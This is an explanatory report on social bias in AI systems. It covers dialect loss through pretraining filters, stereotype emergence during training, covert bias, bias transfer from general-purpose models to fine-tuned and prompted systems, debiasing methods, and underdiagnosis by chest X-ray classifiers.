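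Even these figures may be too high. They come from an automatic classifier trained on Twitter posts. Three native speakers of the dialect checked a sample of the C4 texts it had labelled as dialect, and found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half of them, and in only 23% of those labelled with most confidence. Many were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The classifier can also miss a few lines of dialect in a page of standard English, which would make the figures too low.

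The dialect texts in the collections are often poor examples of the dialect. The annotators thought that 51% of those in C4 were probably not by native speakers. Most of that 51% did not look human-written, and others were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. About 12% of the documents shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics, which are authentic but not how most people talk to a chatbot. The annotators also rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they hardly agreed on which ones, so that figure is not very reliable. Collecting more text of the same kind would make the dialect less rare but would not improve the quality of the examples.

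### What the filters remove

C4 is old but remains one of the best-documented examples of filtering. Its makers deleted lines without closing punctuation. They also deleted any page that had fewer than five sentences, that software did not classify as English with at least 99% confidence, or that contained a word from a public list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words. The pages identified as English held 1.4 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), and further filtering cut this to 156 billion, about a ninth.

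The word list removed only 8% of the pages that had passed the other filters but 21% of their text, presumably because longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word. The rule ignored context, so it treated a discussion of sexuality much like pornography. Dodge and colleagues found that it disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people.

Newer filters often rely on a quality classifier, which measures a page's quality by its similarity to text that developers have chosen as good, such as Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users have linked to. Developers train a small model to distinguish this reference collection from ordinary web text, then keep the pages that most resemble it.

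Lucy and colleagues ran ten quality and language filters on their websites and found that some of the classifiers selected pages largely by topic. Simple rules also had uneven effects. One widely copied set, which checks such things as page length, repetition and symbols, removed 19% of pages from legal sites and 47% from women's fashion sites, and 16% of counsellors' pages and 42% of jewellery designers'. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Some of this unevenness is harmless, because shops' pages often consist of product names and pictures, from which a language model would learn little. The language filters' handling of pages that mix English with another language is harder to defend, because they treat each page as being in one language and so can discard English written in places where people commonly use two.

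Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. Within African American English, 11 of the 16 scored transcripts of ordinary conversation higher than tweets or song lyrics. But such transcripts are rare online, so even a better filter would keep few of them. Developers who want natural examples would have to find new sources, preferably with the speakers' consent.

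Removing the filters would also have drawbacks, because C4's word list lowered the share of dialect texts that the annotators considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to produce.

### When stereotypes appear

A model might not learn a skew in its training data, so researchers also need to look at models during training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model that developers save during training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers have published both the training data and the checkpoints.

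The tests use paired sentences from two collections, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106 pairs). One sentence might say that Italy is known for being full of lazy people, and the other that it is known for being full of diligent people. The researchers calculated the probability that the model assigns to each sentence, adjusted for length. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher probability, so 50% would mean no overall tendency.

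The smallest OLMo 2 model, with about one billion parameters, had these scores on CrowS-Pairs:

| Point in training | Share of pretraining completed | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 46.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 0.5% | 54.9% |
| 130,000 steps | 6.8% | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 100% | 59.7% |
| After post-training | – | 59.7% |

About two thirds of the rise happened in the first 0.5% of pretraining, and nearly all of it in the first 7%. After that, the score fluctuated between 57.4% and 61.1%. The model's general language ability also improved fastest at the beginning. Other models showed a similar pattern.

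Before training, a model with random weights has learned nothing about people, yet it scored 46.1% overall and 21% on the pairs about religion. The sentences in a pair must therefore differ in ways unrelated to stereotypes, and an unbiased model would not necessarily score 50%. Changes during training are more informative than the score itself. On religion, the score rose from 21% to 43% during pretraining, which suggests that the model moved toward stereotypes, even though a final score below 50% would on its own suggest a tendency against them.

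### Word co-occurrence

Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes appear early because they are partly patterns in which words occur near one another, and a language model has to learn such patterns before it can write fluently. To test this, they measured the patterns in the training text with pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For two words u and v,

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [c(u, v) × M ÷ (c(u) × c(v))],

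where M is the number of words in the text, c(u) and c(v) are how often each word occurs, and c(u, v) is how often u occurs with v within 40 words of it. (The researchers added one to each count to avoid zeros.) Suppose a text of 100 million words mentions "Italy" 10,000 times:

| Word | Occurrences | Occurrences of "Italy" with the word nearby | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 5,000 | 256 | log₂ 512 = 9 |
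| diligent | 2,500 | 32 | log₂ 128 = 7 |

"Lazy" appears near "Italy" eight times as often as "diligent" does, but it is also twice as common in general, so the association is four times as strong. On the base-2 logarithmic scale of pointwise mutual information (PMI), this is a difference of two. Only the difference matters here, because with such a wide window even unrelated words would have a PMI of about 6.3.

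The researchers calculated this difference for each pair of sentences and checked whether it predicted which sentence the model rated as more probable, after accounting for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no relationship, but from step 2,000 onwards the relationship was positive in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, on both collections of sentences. In OLMo 2, it persisted through post-training.

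C4 shows a similar link between text and model. Dodge and colleagues counted emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mention particular ethnic groups. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". They then had a model built on T5 answer 294,000 questions, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. "Jewish" was among the groups the model most often linked with good qualities, and "Arab" was among those it most often linked with bad ones. The gap in the text depended on the source, at 4.5 percentage points in New York Times articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles.

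### Changing the data

A correlation between bias in the training text and bias in the model does not show that the text caused the bias. A stronger test is to change the text and keep everything else the same. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), who built the Pythia models, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last part of the training text and retrained the models from that point. This reduced the models' measured gender bias.

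The result also helps explain the flat scores after the first 7% of pretraining. Later data can evidently still change a model's associations, but in ordinary training it rarely does, probably because later text contains much the same associations as earlier text.

In a broader comparison, Yahia and colleagues tested 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet, where 50% on either test means no overall preference for stereotypes. No dataset came close to removing the bias on both tests. Leaving out Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both, but the race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests, and the overall scores barely changed.

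Quality filtering also had mixed effects. The researchers compared models trained on a whole collection with models trained on the 10% of its documents that a quality classifier ranked highest. The filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one collection and lowered it by 1.85 points in another. It raised the StereoSet score in both.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers also tested ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores spanned 3.9 points, more than the filter's effect in either collection. On the 72 pairs about physical appearance, their scores spanned 19 points. These models were smaller than the ones in the filter comparison, so the spread is only a rough guide, but it makes the apparent reversal between the two collections weak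 evidence. A safer conclusion is that nobody can yet predict from one collection how a filter will affect bias in another.

Keeping only the 3% of documents that an educational-quality classifier ranked highest had a larger effect, lowering the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0% and the StereoSet score from 61.9% to 60.0%. But of the collections Deas and colleagues examined, FineWeb-Edu, which also selects for educational value, had the least African American English. A developer who chose filters by stereotype scores alone might therefore produce a model trained on very little of the dialect.

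### Whose judgements shape post-training

After pretraining, developers turn the model into an assistant through rounds of fine-tuning, together called post-training. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual stages. The model first learns from selected examples of prompts and good responses. Annotators then compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind that annotators choose.

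The second stage commonly assumes that every response has a hidden score r, called its reward, and that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A single reward model gives each response one score for all users, so it averages over annotators much as ordinary training averages over groups. Suppose 80% of annotators come from a group in which nine in ten prefer response A, and 20% from a group in which nine in ten prefer B. A wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. Training then pushes the model towards A for all users, including those who would mostly choose B. If half the annotators came from each group, the responses would tie.

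Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators would not correct this bias, just as adding more records does not correct a biased label. Annotators also see only the responses that developers show them, and that selection can further skew the data.

Developers often train a separate reward model to imitate the annotators, and this model can also be biased. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), earlier research found that reward models were on average about 4% less accurate with text in African American English and often gave it lower scores, which steers assistants away from the dialect. However, Deas and colleagues mention a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Those users would still want a chatbot to understand the dialect.

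Post-training barely changed OLMo 2's overall bias score, but the score on pairs about race fell from 60.0% to 56.3%, while the score on pairs about nationality rose from 53.2% to 57.9%.

Yahia and colleagues also looked for changes from post-training inside three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They disrupted the stereotyped association by adding random noise to a model's internal representation of the group's name, such as "Italy". They then restored parts of the model's internal state one at a time to see which brought the association back. The same parts did so before and after post-training. States copied from one version of a model to the other, in either direction, worked about as well as the receiving version's own. Post-training seems to have left the learned associations in place and changed only how strongly they affect the output.

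An experiment on a different kind of bias gave a similar result. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied 32 mostly cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The researchers fine-tuned each of two pretrained models separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

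Fine-tuning still matters. In one of the two models, the tendency to judge arguments by whether their conclusions are believable rose from −0.03 before fine-tuning to 0.50 afterwards, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers interpret this as fine-tuning bringing out tendencies that pretraining has already created. Whether social bias also survives when another company adapts the model to its own product is a separate question.

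### Overt and covert bias

Stereotype scores are weak evidence of how an assistant treats the people who use it. They compare the probabilities of two sentences, which is not what people use chatbots for, and the largest model that Yahia and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The researchers also gave models multiple-choice questions about people. The smaller models tended to pick the same letter whatever the question, which moved their bias scores towards zero and made the models look fairer than they were.

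Bias can also be hard to detect in a finished assistant, because developers have trained it to avoid offensive statements. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) separated overt bias, which appears when a prompt names a group, from covert bias, which appears when the prompt only hints at it. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that the models they tested described African Americans in comparatively positive terms when the prompt mentioned race, but judged a speaker negatively when the only clue was that the text was in African American English. The gap was widest in models trained with human feedback, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

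Post-training is a plausible explanation. Annotators can easily spot and reject an insulting statement about a named group, but they are much less likely to notice that a model judges two speakers differently when each response looks reasonable on its own. Cues other than dialect can also bring out hidden associations. Bai and colleagues (2025) found stereotyped associations in models that pass explicit tests for bias.

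Covert bias against African American English persists in models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found it in both open and closed models. The bias was stronger when a model compared texts in two dialects side by side, which could matter when an employer asks a model to rank applicants. However, the experiments measured which stereotypes the models associated with each text, and the researchers leave the effect on actual decisions to future work.

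### When the output is more skewed than the data

A model can exaggerate a skew in its training data as well as reproduce it. Suppose 70% of the doctors in a set of pictures are men. A system that must guess a doctor's sex from the job title alone makes the fewest mistakes by always answering "man", so it labels 100% of the doctors as men.

An image generator can produce different images for the same prompt, so in principle it could show men in 70% of its pictures of doctors. But Biderman and colleagues report that matching the training data to a desired proportion does not reliably produce that proportion in the output. No known training method would ensure that a generator shows women in each profession as often as they actually work in it.

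Captions may partly explain why an image generator's output can look more skewed than its training data. A training set might have 100 pictures of mechanics, 80 of men and 20 of women. If 15 of the women's captions say "female mechanic" and the other captions just say "mechanic", then 80 of the 85 pictures with the plain caption show men, or 94%. A user who types "mechanic" is asking for something like those 85 pictures. The generator might then seem to amplify the skew from 80% to 94% when it has only matched the prompt to the captions.

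Experiments on classifiers suggest another cause. Hall and others (2022), cited by Biderman and colleagues, found that bias amplification occurs mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than what the model is supposed to classify. This resembles the shortcuts that narrow models learn.

Developers can hide the skew without changing the model's underlying associations. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company began adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which made the pictures more varied.

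### Training on model-written text

Models increasingly learn from the output of other models. This began before chatbots were common. The website that contributed the most text to the training dataset C4 was Google's patent search, which machine-translates foreign patents into English. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, though applicants may have supplied some of the English versions. Since then, chatbots have added text to the web, and developers also deliberately use models to generate training examples.

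Training models on the output of earlier models could make a rare dialect rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of human writing is in the dialect, and each model reproduces it at only 80% of its share in the training data. If each new model learned only from the previous one's output, the dialect's share would fall to 0.8% after one round and 0.33% after five, and would keep falling. If half of each model's training data were still human writing, the dialect's share of the training data would settle at about 0.83%. The loss therefore depends heavily on how much human text developers keep.

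Biderman and colleagues list as an open question whether model-written data compounds bias in this way or merely makes it harder to detect. Detection could well become harder, because a polite assistant's text contains few slurs for a filter to catch but may still describe speakers of one dialect as less capable than speakers of another.

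## Does bias in a general-purpose model reach the systems built on it?

Most organisations that use a general-purpose model did not train it. A recruitment firm (the deployer) might take a model from the company that made it (the provider) and adapt it to sort CVs. If the model associates surgeons with men, the firm's tool may do the same, or the firm's own data may replace that association with another.

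*Bias transfer* occurs when a pretrained model's bias passes into the systems adapted from it. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *bias transfer hypothesis* for the theory that this happens and causes harm in the new task. If the hypothesis is right, a provider could make thousands of products fairer by correcting one model. Otherwise, such a correction will achieve little, and each deployer has to examine its own data.

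### Evidence that fine-tuning data matter more

Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They fine-tuned it for two tasks. The first was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed, using more than 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations. The second was to flag toxic comments, using nearly 130,000 hand-labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

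The researchers measured bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning and in the resulting classifiers afterwards. For occupations, they compared the probabilities that RoBERTa gave to sentences such as "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon", then how often the classifier recognised surgeons whose biographies had originally used "she" or "he". For comments, they measured how negative RoBERTa's words were when it completed sentences about groups such as gay people or Muslims, then how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned those groups.

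The researchers altered the pretrained model to test whether its bias caused the bias in the finished classifier. In one version, they used an algorithm to remove much of the gender association from the model's internal representations of words. This reduced the bias before fine-tuning, but the finished classifier hardly changed. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she".

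In another version, they skipped pretraining and started from random weights. Across occupations, this classifier's bias had a correlation of 0.93 with the pretrained classifier's, so the biographies alone were enough to teach a model nearly the same bias. For toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64, but this result is harder to interpret because accuracy fell from 94.3% to 67.4% without pretraining.

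Bias before and after fine-tuning correlated in the ordinary models, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for the groups mentioned in comments. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to cultural patterns that appear in both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data. Their regression analysis supports this explanation. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in women's recognition rate relative to men's, while a large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a rise of only 0.5%.

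In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated most of these experiments at the bank Wells Fargo with BERT, a similar model, and got similar results.

Neither team found that simply balancing the fine-tuning data solved the problem. When Steed and colleagues gave each occupation equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies, the pattern of bias stayed almost the same, probably because biographies of men and women also differ in their other words. But when Baksi and colleagues deleted the 75 words that BERT represented as most similar to "he" and "she", bias fell in every occupation.

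Steed and colleagues also removed from the toxicity data every comment that mentioned the groups. Without pretraining, the model's pattern of bias then had almost no correlation with the original pattern (0.09). With pretraining, the correlation was 0.93. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had learned from the web that people often use words such as "gay" as insults. Fine-tuning could not correct associations with words that were missing from its data. The result is evidence for bias transfer, although later researchers mostly cite the paper against it.

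### Associations that survive in image models

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. Consider a simple model that decides whether a picture shows a dog by calculating a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and converting it into a probability. Here x₁ is 1 if the picture contains a snout, x₂ is 1 if it contains a person, and both are otherwise 0. For each picture, fine-tuning changes each weight by

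change in w = step size × (label − prediction) × x.

If none of the fine-tuning pictures contains a person, x₂ is always 0, so w₂ never changes. Any link between people and dogs that the model learned in pretraining will remain and will affect its output when a later picture contains a person. Large networks are more complicated because fine-tuning can also change the features themselves.

The researchers tested this by deliberately introducing a bias. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a model on the whole collection, and fine-tuned it for other tasks on pictures without squares. The fine-tuned model often misclassified test pictures it had previously got right when a square was added to them. The effect was weaker when they retrained the whole network than when they retrained only the last layer. How often the square had appeared in pretraining made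 no clear difference.

Biases that were more natural also survived fine-tuning. In one experiment, dogs always appeared with people in the pretraining pictures, but cats did not. After fine-tuning on pictures without people, the model was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was present. In another, the pretraining photographs over-represented older men and younger women. The model still associated men with old age after fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young women.

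The last bias Salman and colleagues tested was already present in an ordinary ImageNet model, which associates yellow circles with tennis balls. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the model still reacted to yellow circles pasted onto the pictures. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 did not, which is good evidence that the reaction came from pretraining.

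### Bias in prompted language models

Prompting does not change a model's weights, so it cannot overwrite what the model learned in training. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple, examined how prompting affects bias in four language models: Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon and Mistral. The study used 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The mechanic phoned the nurse because she was late" (an invented example). In half of the sentences the pronoun could refer to either person, and in the other half only one reading makes sense.

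The researchers first measured the model's own bias from the occupation it chose when it simply continued a text. They then prompted it with a multiple-choice question about who the pronoun referred to. Earlier studies had mostly used different measures before and after adaptation, but this one used the same measure for both. An occupation's *selection bias* is

(how often the model picks it when the pronoun is "he") − (how often it picks it when the pronoun is "she").

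Suppose a model picks the mechanic in 80% of the sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she". Its selection bias for mechanics is +50 percentage points, where a positive number means a lean towards men. If the figures are 70% and 35% when someone prompts the model, the selection bias is +35. The table adds two occupations, also with invented numbers.

| Occupation | Model's own bias | Bias when prompted |
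|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 80 − 30 = +50 | 70 − 35 = +35 |
| Nurse | 20 − 80 = −60 | 25 − 70 = −45 |
| Writer | 45 − 55 = −10 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| Average size, ignoring the sign | 40 | 28 |

The two columns have a correlation of more than 0.99, even though the average bias fell by almost a third. A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, in roughly the same proportions, but it doesn't measure whether the bias is as large as before.

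Across 40 real occupations, the correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models. In the larger Llama 3 model, the pattern of bias carried over, but the average selection bias fell by more than half with prompting, from 22.0 points to 9.9.

The researchers also found correlations for other characteristics, from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socio-economic status. The figure of 0.98 for age is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it comes from comparing only two groups, old and non-old, over five runs. With two groups, the correlation will be close to 1 whenever the same group comes out worse both times and the runs vary little.

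None of these correlations proves that the model's own bias caused its bias when prompted, and Sivakumar and colleagues don't claim that. Both measurements come from the same weights and the same sentences, so we should expect some agreement. The correlations also don't show how much fairer the prompted model would become if a provider reduced the original bias. Finding that out requires an experiment that changes the original bias.

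Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested whether bias in a general-purpose model reaches the systems built on it, though with models adapted by further training. They started with questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", which a model could answer with "women" or "men". Llama 3.1 gave the stereotyped answer an average probability of 78%. The researchers reduced this to 53% by retraining the model to treat the two answers more equally. They also retrained two smaller models, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, in the same way.

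They then used two methods to adapt the original and corrected versions to predict income, employment and credit risk from personal records written out as sentences. One was to freeze the language model and train a simple classifier on its internal representations. The other was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

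Three models, three datasets and three measures of the gap between men and women gave 27 comparisons for each method. The corrected version had the smaller gap in 24 of them with a frozen model and in 23 with LoRA. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, although the correction may also have changed the models in other ways. Many of the improvements were tiny. For example, with LoRA, the gap between men and women in how often Llama predicted a high income fell from 30.8 percentage points to 30.3. On the small credit dataset, the gap in favourable predictions halved for Phi-3 but more than doubled for Llama.

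Steed and colleagues mention an earlier result that is consistent with this. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues found in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning a model to reduce bias could also reduce bias in later tasks.

### Debiasing prompts

A deployer who can only prompt a model might try asking it to be fair. Sivakumar and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, and the table shows the average selection bias, in percentage points, for three of them.

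| Model | No debiasing | Instruction to be fair | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.8 | 25.8 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.9 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 |
| Falcon 40B | 28.2 | 29.7 | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.8 | 27.1 | 16.4 | 19.9 |

(The published starting figures for Mistral are identical to those for Llama 3 8B in every column, which is probably a copying error. Mistral's bias in related tests was also close to 28.)

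The instruction to be fair made little difference, and the bias rose slightly in two of the models. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), also tested an instruction to be biased. Asking Llama 3 8B for an answer that "embraces misogyny and gender bias" raised its average bias to 32.8 points, and asking it to promote gender equality lowered it to 25.8, a difference of only seven points.

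In the placeholder method, the model is given the question first with neutral terms in place of the real ones, then with the original terms. Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no method worked consistently, largely because the correlation with the model's own bias remained at 0.88 or higher in three of the four models. But the average bias fell in all four, so for gender this method looks more useful than their conclusion suggests. However, it can reduce accuracy. Falcon's fell from 93% to 77% on the sentences with only one sensible reading, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 77% to 59% in a separate test on questions about people's physical appearance.

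The last method opens the prompt with a false generalisation, such as that most flutists are men and most drummers are women. This overcorrected the larger Llama model, leaving it with a bias against the usual stereotypes that was nearly twice as large as its original bias. An employer could hardly use such a prompt to judge real applicants.

Worked examples in the prompt can also reduce bias. When the researchers gave Llama 3 8B 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, concentrating on the occupations with the worst bias, its average bias fell from 27.8 points to 15.1. They had to know in advance which occupations those were.

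All four models are much weaker than today's leading ones. The researchers suggest that better reasoning might make debiasing prompts more effective, but four models are too few to establish this.

### Overwriting inherited bias

Deployers who can retrain a model have more options. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) studied image models and let fine-tuning change every layer. They pretrained one model to classify faces as male or female, so that it would be very sensitive to gender, and three others on less gendered tasks, such as detecting hats. They fine-tuned all four on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise each of 11 attributes.

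The gendered model ended up no more biased than the others on seven attributes, but more biased on the remaining four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). Inherited bias was more likely to matter when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few pictures to fine-tune on. The gendered model's disadvantage disappeared with about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

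Changing the mix of pictures worked faster than adding more. In one dataset, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and a fine-tuned model's false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. The researchers adjusted the fine-tuning data while keeping the number of pictures the same:

| Women's share of eye-bag pictures | Gap in false positive rates | AUC |
|---|---|---|
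| 20% | 46 points | 88 |
| 30% | 27 points | 88 |
| 40% | 5 points | 85 |

The test pictures stayed at 20% throughout, so the fine-tuning data that gave the fairest results did not match the test population. Giving more weight to existing pictures of women with eye bags also helped, but less. At the equivalent of 40%, the gap was still 17 points.

A similar approach worked for representation bias. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned models to recognise household objects from around the world, using 128 pictures, of which 10% came from a geographically diverse collection. A model pretrained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer regions, had the correct object among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for a model pretrained on more diverse pictures. Raising the diverse share of the fine-tuning data to 20%, or about 13 more pictures, lifted the ImageNet model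 to 21.7%. Both models still performed poorly, but the extra diverse pictures improved accuracy more than changing the pretrained model did.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies adapted their models. Salman and colleagues found that scattering yellow squares evenly across the fine-tuning pictures removed the planted bias when they retrained the whole network, but not when they froze most of it. Wang and Russakovsky retrained the whole network, and they think this explains why they were more optimistic about correcting inherited bias.

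To overwrite an association, a deployer needs both weights that can change and examples that contradict the association. In the experiments with dogs and people, the bias survived full fine-tuning, which retrains every layer, because no picture contradicted it. The examples also have to address the features the model uses. Balancing "he" and "she" biographies failed with text models whose input excluded the pronouns, but deleting other gendered words worked.

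LoRA lies between freezing a model and retraining all of it. If a layer's weights form a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, full fine-tuning can change all 16.8 million of them. LoRA instead learns two narrow grids, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original grid. In this example it trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as full fine-tuning.

*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on tasks that included detecting hate speech and classifying faces. It found no consistent difference in fairness, even though LoRA is the more limited method. LoRA treated groups less equally than full fine-tuning with one image model, but not with a stronger one. Most of these tests compared accuracy between groups, so they do not show how much inherited stereotyping remains after each method.

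The type of model may matter too. BERT and RoBERTa fill in missing words and are small by current standards. The version of BERT that Baksi and colleagues used has 110 million parameters. The Apple researchers' smallest model predicts the next word and has seven billion parameters. But the studies of small models used full fine-tuning and the Apple study used prompting, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the method. Arzaghi and colleagues' results suggest that some bias does transfer when developers fine-tune larger models. However, their records included each person's sex, so the models could apply gender stereotypes directly, whereas the biographies had no pronouns.

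A third difference is how researchers measured bias. According to a University of Edinburgh thesis, *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, small differences between measures have led to contradictory results, and the most common measure for pretrained language models does not predict bias in the finished system. A weak correlation may therefore mean only that two tests measured different things. Sivakumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using one measure throughout, but doing so also makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

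For occupations, though, Steed and colleagues used the same test on every finished classifier and found almost the same bias with or without pretraining, so differences in measurement cannot explain this main result. The fine-tuning data were enough to produce the bias in that task.

### What deployers can change

A deployer who retrains a model can correct more of its bias than a deployer who only prompts it. A recruitment firm with access to the model's weights can collect examples that contradict an unwanted association, delete words that act as proxies, or make under-represented cases count for more in training. Retraining can also introduce new bias, so the firm needs to test the finished system on the task and people it will be used for. A provider's report that the original model is fair would not reveal bias learned from the firm's own past hiring decisions.

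A firm that only prompts a model can change the instructions, the examples and the information about each applicant, but it depends on the provider to change what the model has learned. Some firms can only prompt, because they lack the computing power or data to retrain a model, or because the provider does not release the weights. They can still choose between models. Without debiasing, the larger Llama 3 model had about a third of the smaller one's average bias, and less than Falcon or Mistral had with any of the three debiasing methods in the table.

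## Are general-purpose models less biased than narrow ones at the same medical task?

Broader models have not been consistently fairer than narrow ones when researchers have run both on the same chest X-rays. In the most closely matched test, the gaps between racial groups were about the same size for both kinds of model.

Some of the broader models are medical foundation models, which developers pretrain on large collections of medical images and then adapt to particular diseases. Others are general-purpose language models such as GPT-5. The evidence on both comes from tests rather than clinical use. In the X-ray studies, researchers ran models on stored images from real patients. In most of the language-model studies, researchers changed the patient's stated race or sex in a written case and checked whether the model's answer changed.

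### Narrow chest X-ray classifiers

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained narrow classifiers on three public collections of chest X-rays and on a combination of all three, totalling 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They measured how often the classifiers answered "no finding", meaning no disease detected, for patients who were ill, and called this the underdiagnosis rate. They considered this the most worrying error because a hospital that used such a model to decide whom to see first would make these patients wait. A patient with the wrong diagnosis would at least see a doctor, who might notice the mistake.

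In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the classifiers underdiagnosed women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, more often than other groups. Patients in two of these groups were often underdiagnosed at an even higher rate. Classifiers trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, also underdiagnosed women and younger patients most. In the third collection, men and people over 80 were underdiagnosed most, but it contained few people over 80 and came from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses its doctors are studying.

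A shortage of data on women probably doesn't explain why the classifiers missed their illnesses more often, since 48% of the MIMIC-CXR images were of women. A shortage also tends to increase both missed illnesses and false alarms, but the groups with more missed illnesses had fewer false alarms.

### Labels, disease rates and thresholds

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspected that the labels were biased. Software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group of patients. The reports themselves could also be wrong, because earlier research had found that doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups.

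Bernhardt and colleagues argued that underdiagnosis is hard to study because disease rates and label quality both differ between groups, as Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) recount in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. Mukherjee and colleagues argued that researchers must account for other differences between patients before attributing a gap to race.

An invented example shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, and in both groups a certain shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. In group A, the shadow raises the odds of disease from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. In group B, it raises them from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. A model that can recognise the group and flags everyone above 40% will flag a patient with the shadow from group A but not one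 from group B.

Now suppose the disease is equally common in both groups, but the reports record only half of group B's cases. The model will learn that 25% of group B's patients with the shadow are ill, and again it will flag only the patient from group A. Its scores for group B were accurate in the first example but are too low in this one. The records show fewer cases in group B in both examples, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

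Both causes lower the scores of a whole group without changing the order of the patients within it. Suppose healthy patients in group A have an average score of 0 and ill patients an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and that all scores in group B are half a point lower. With a threshold of 1 for everybody, and scores that follow the normal bell curve, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
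|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 16% | 31% |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 16% | 7% |
| AUC | 92 | 92 |

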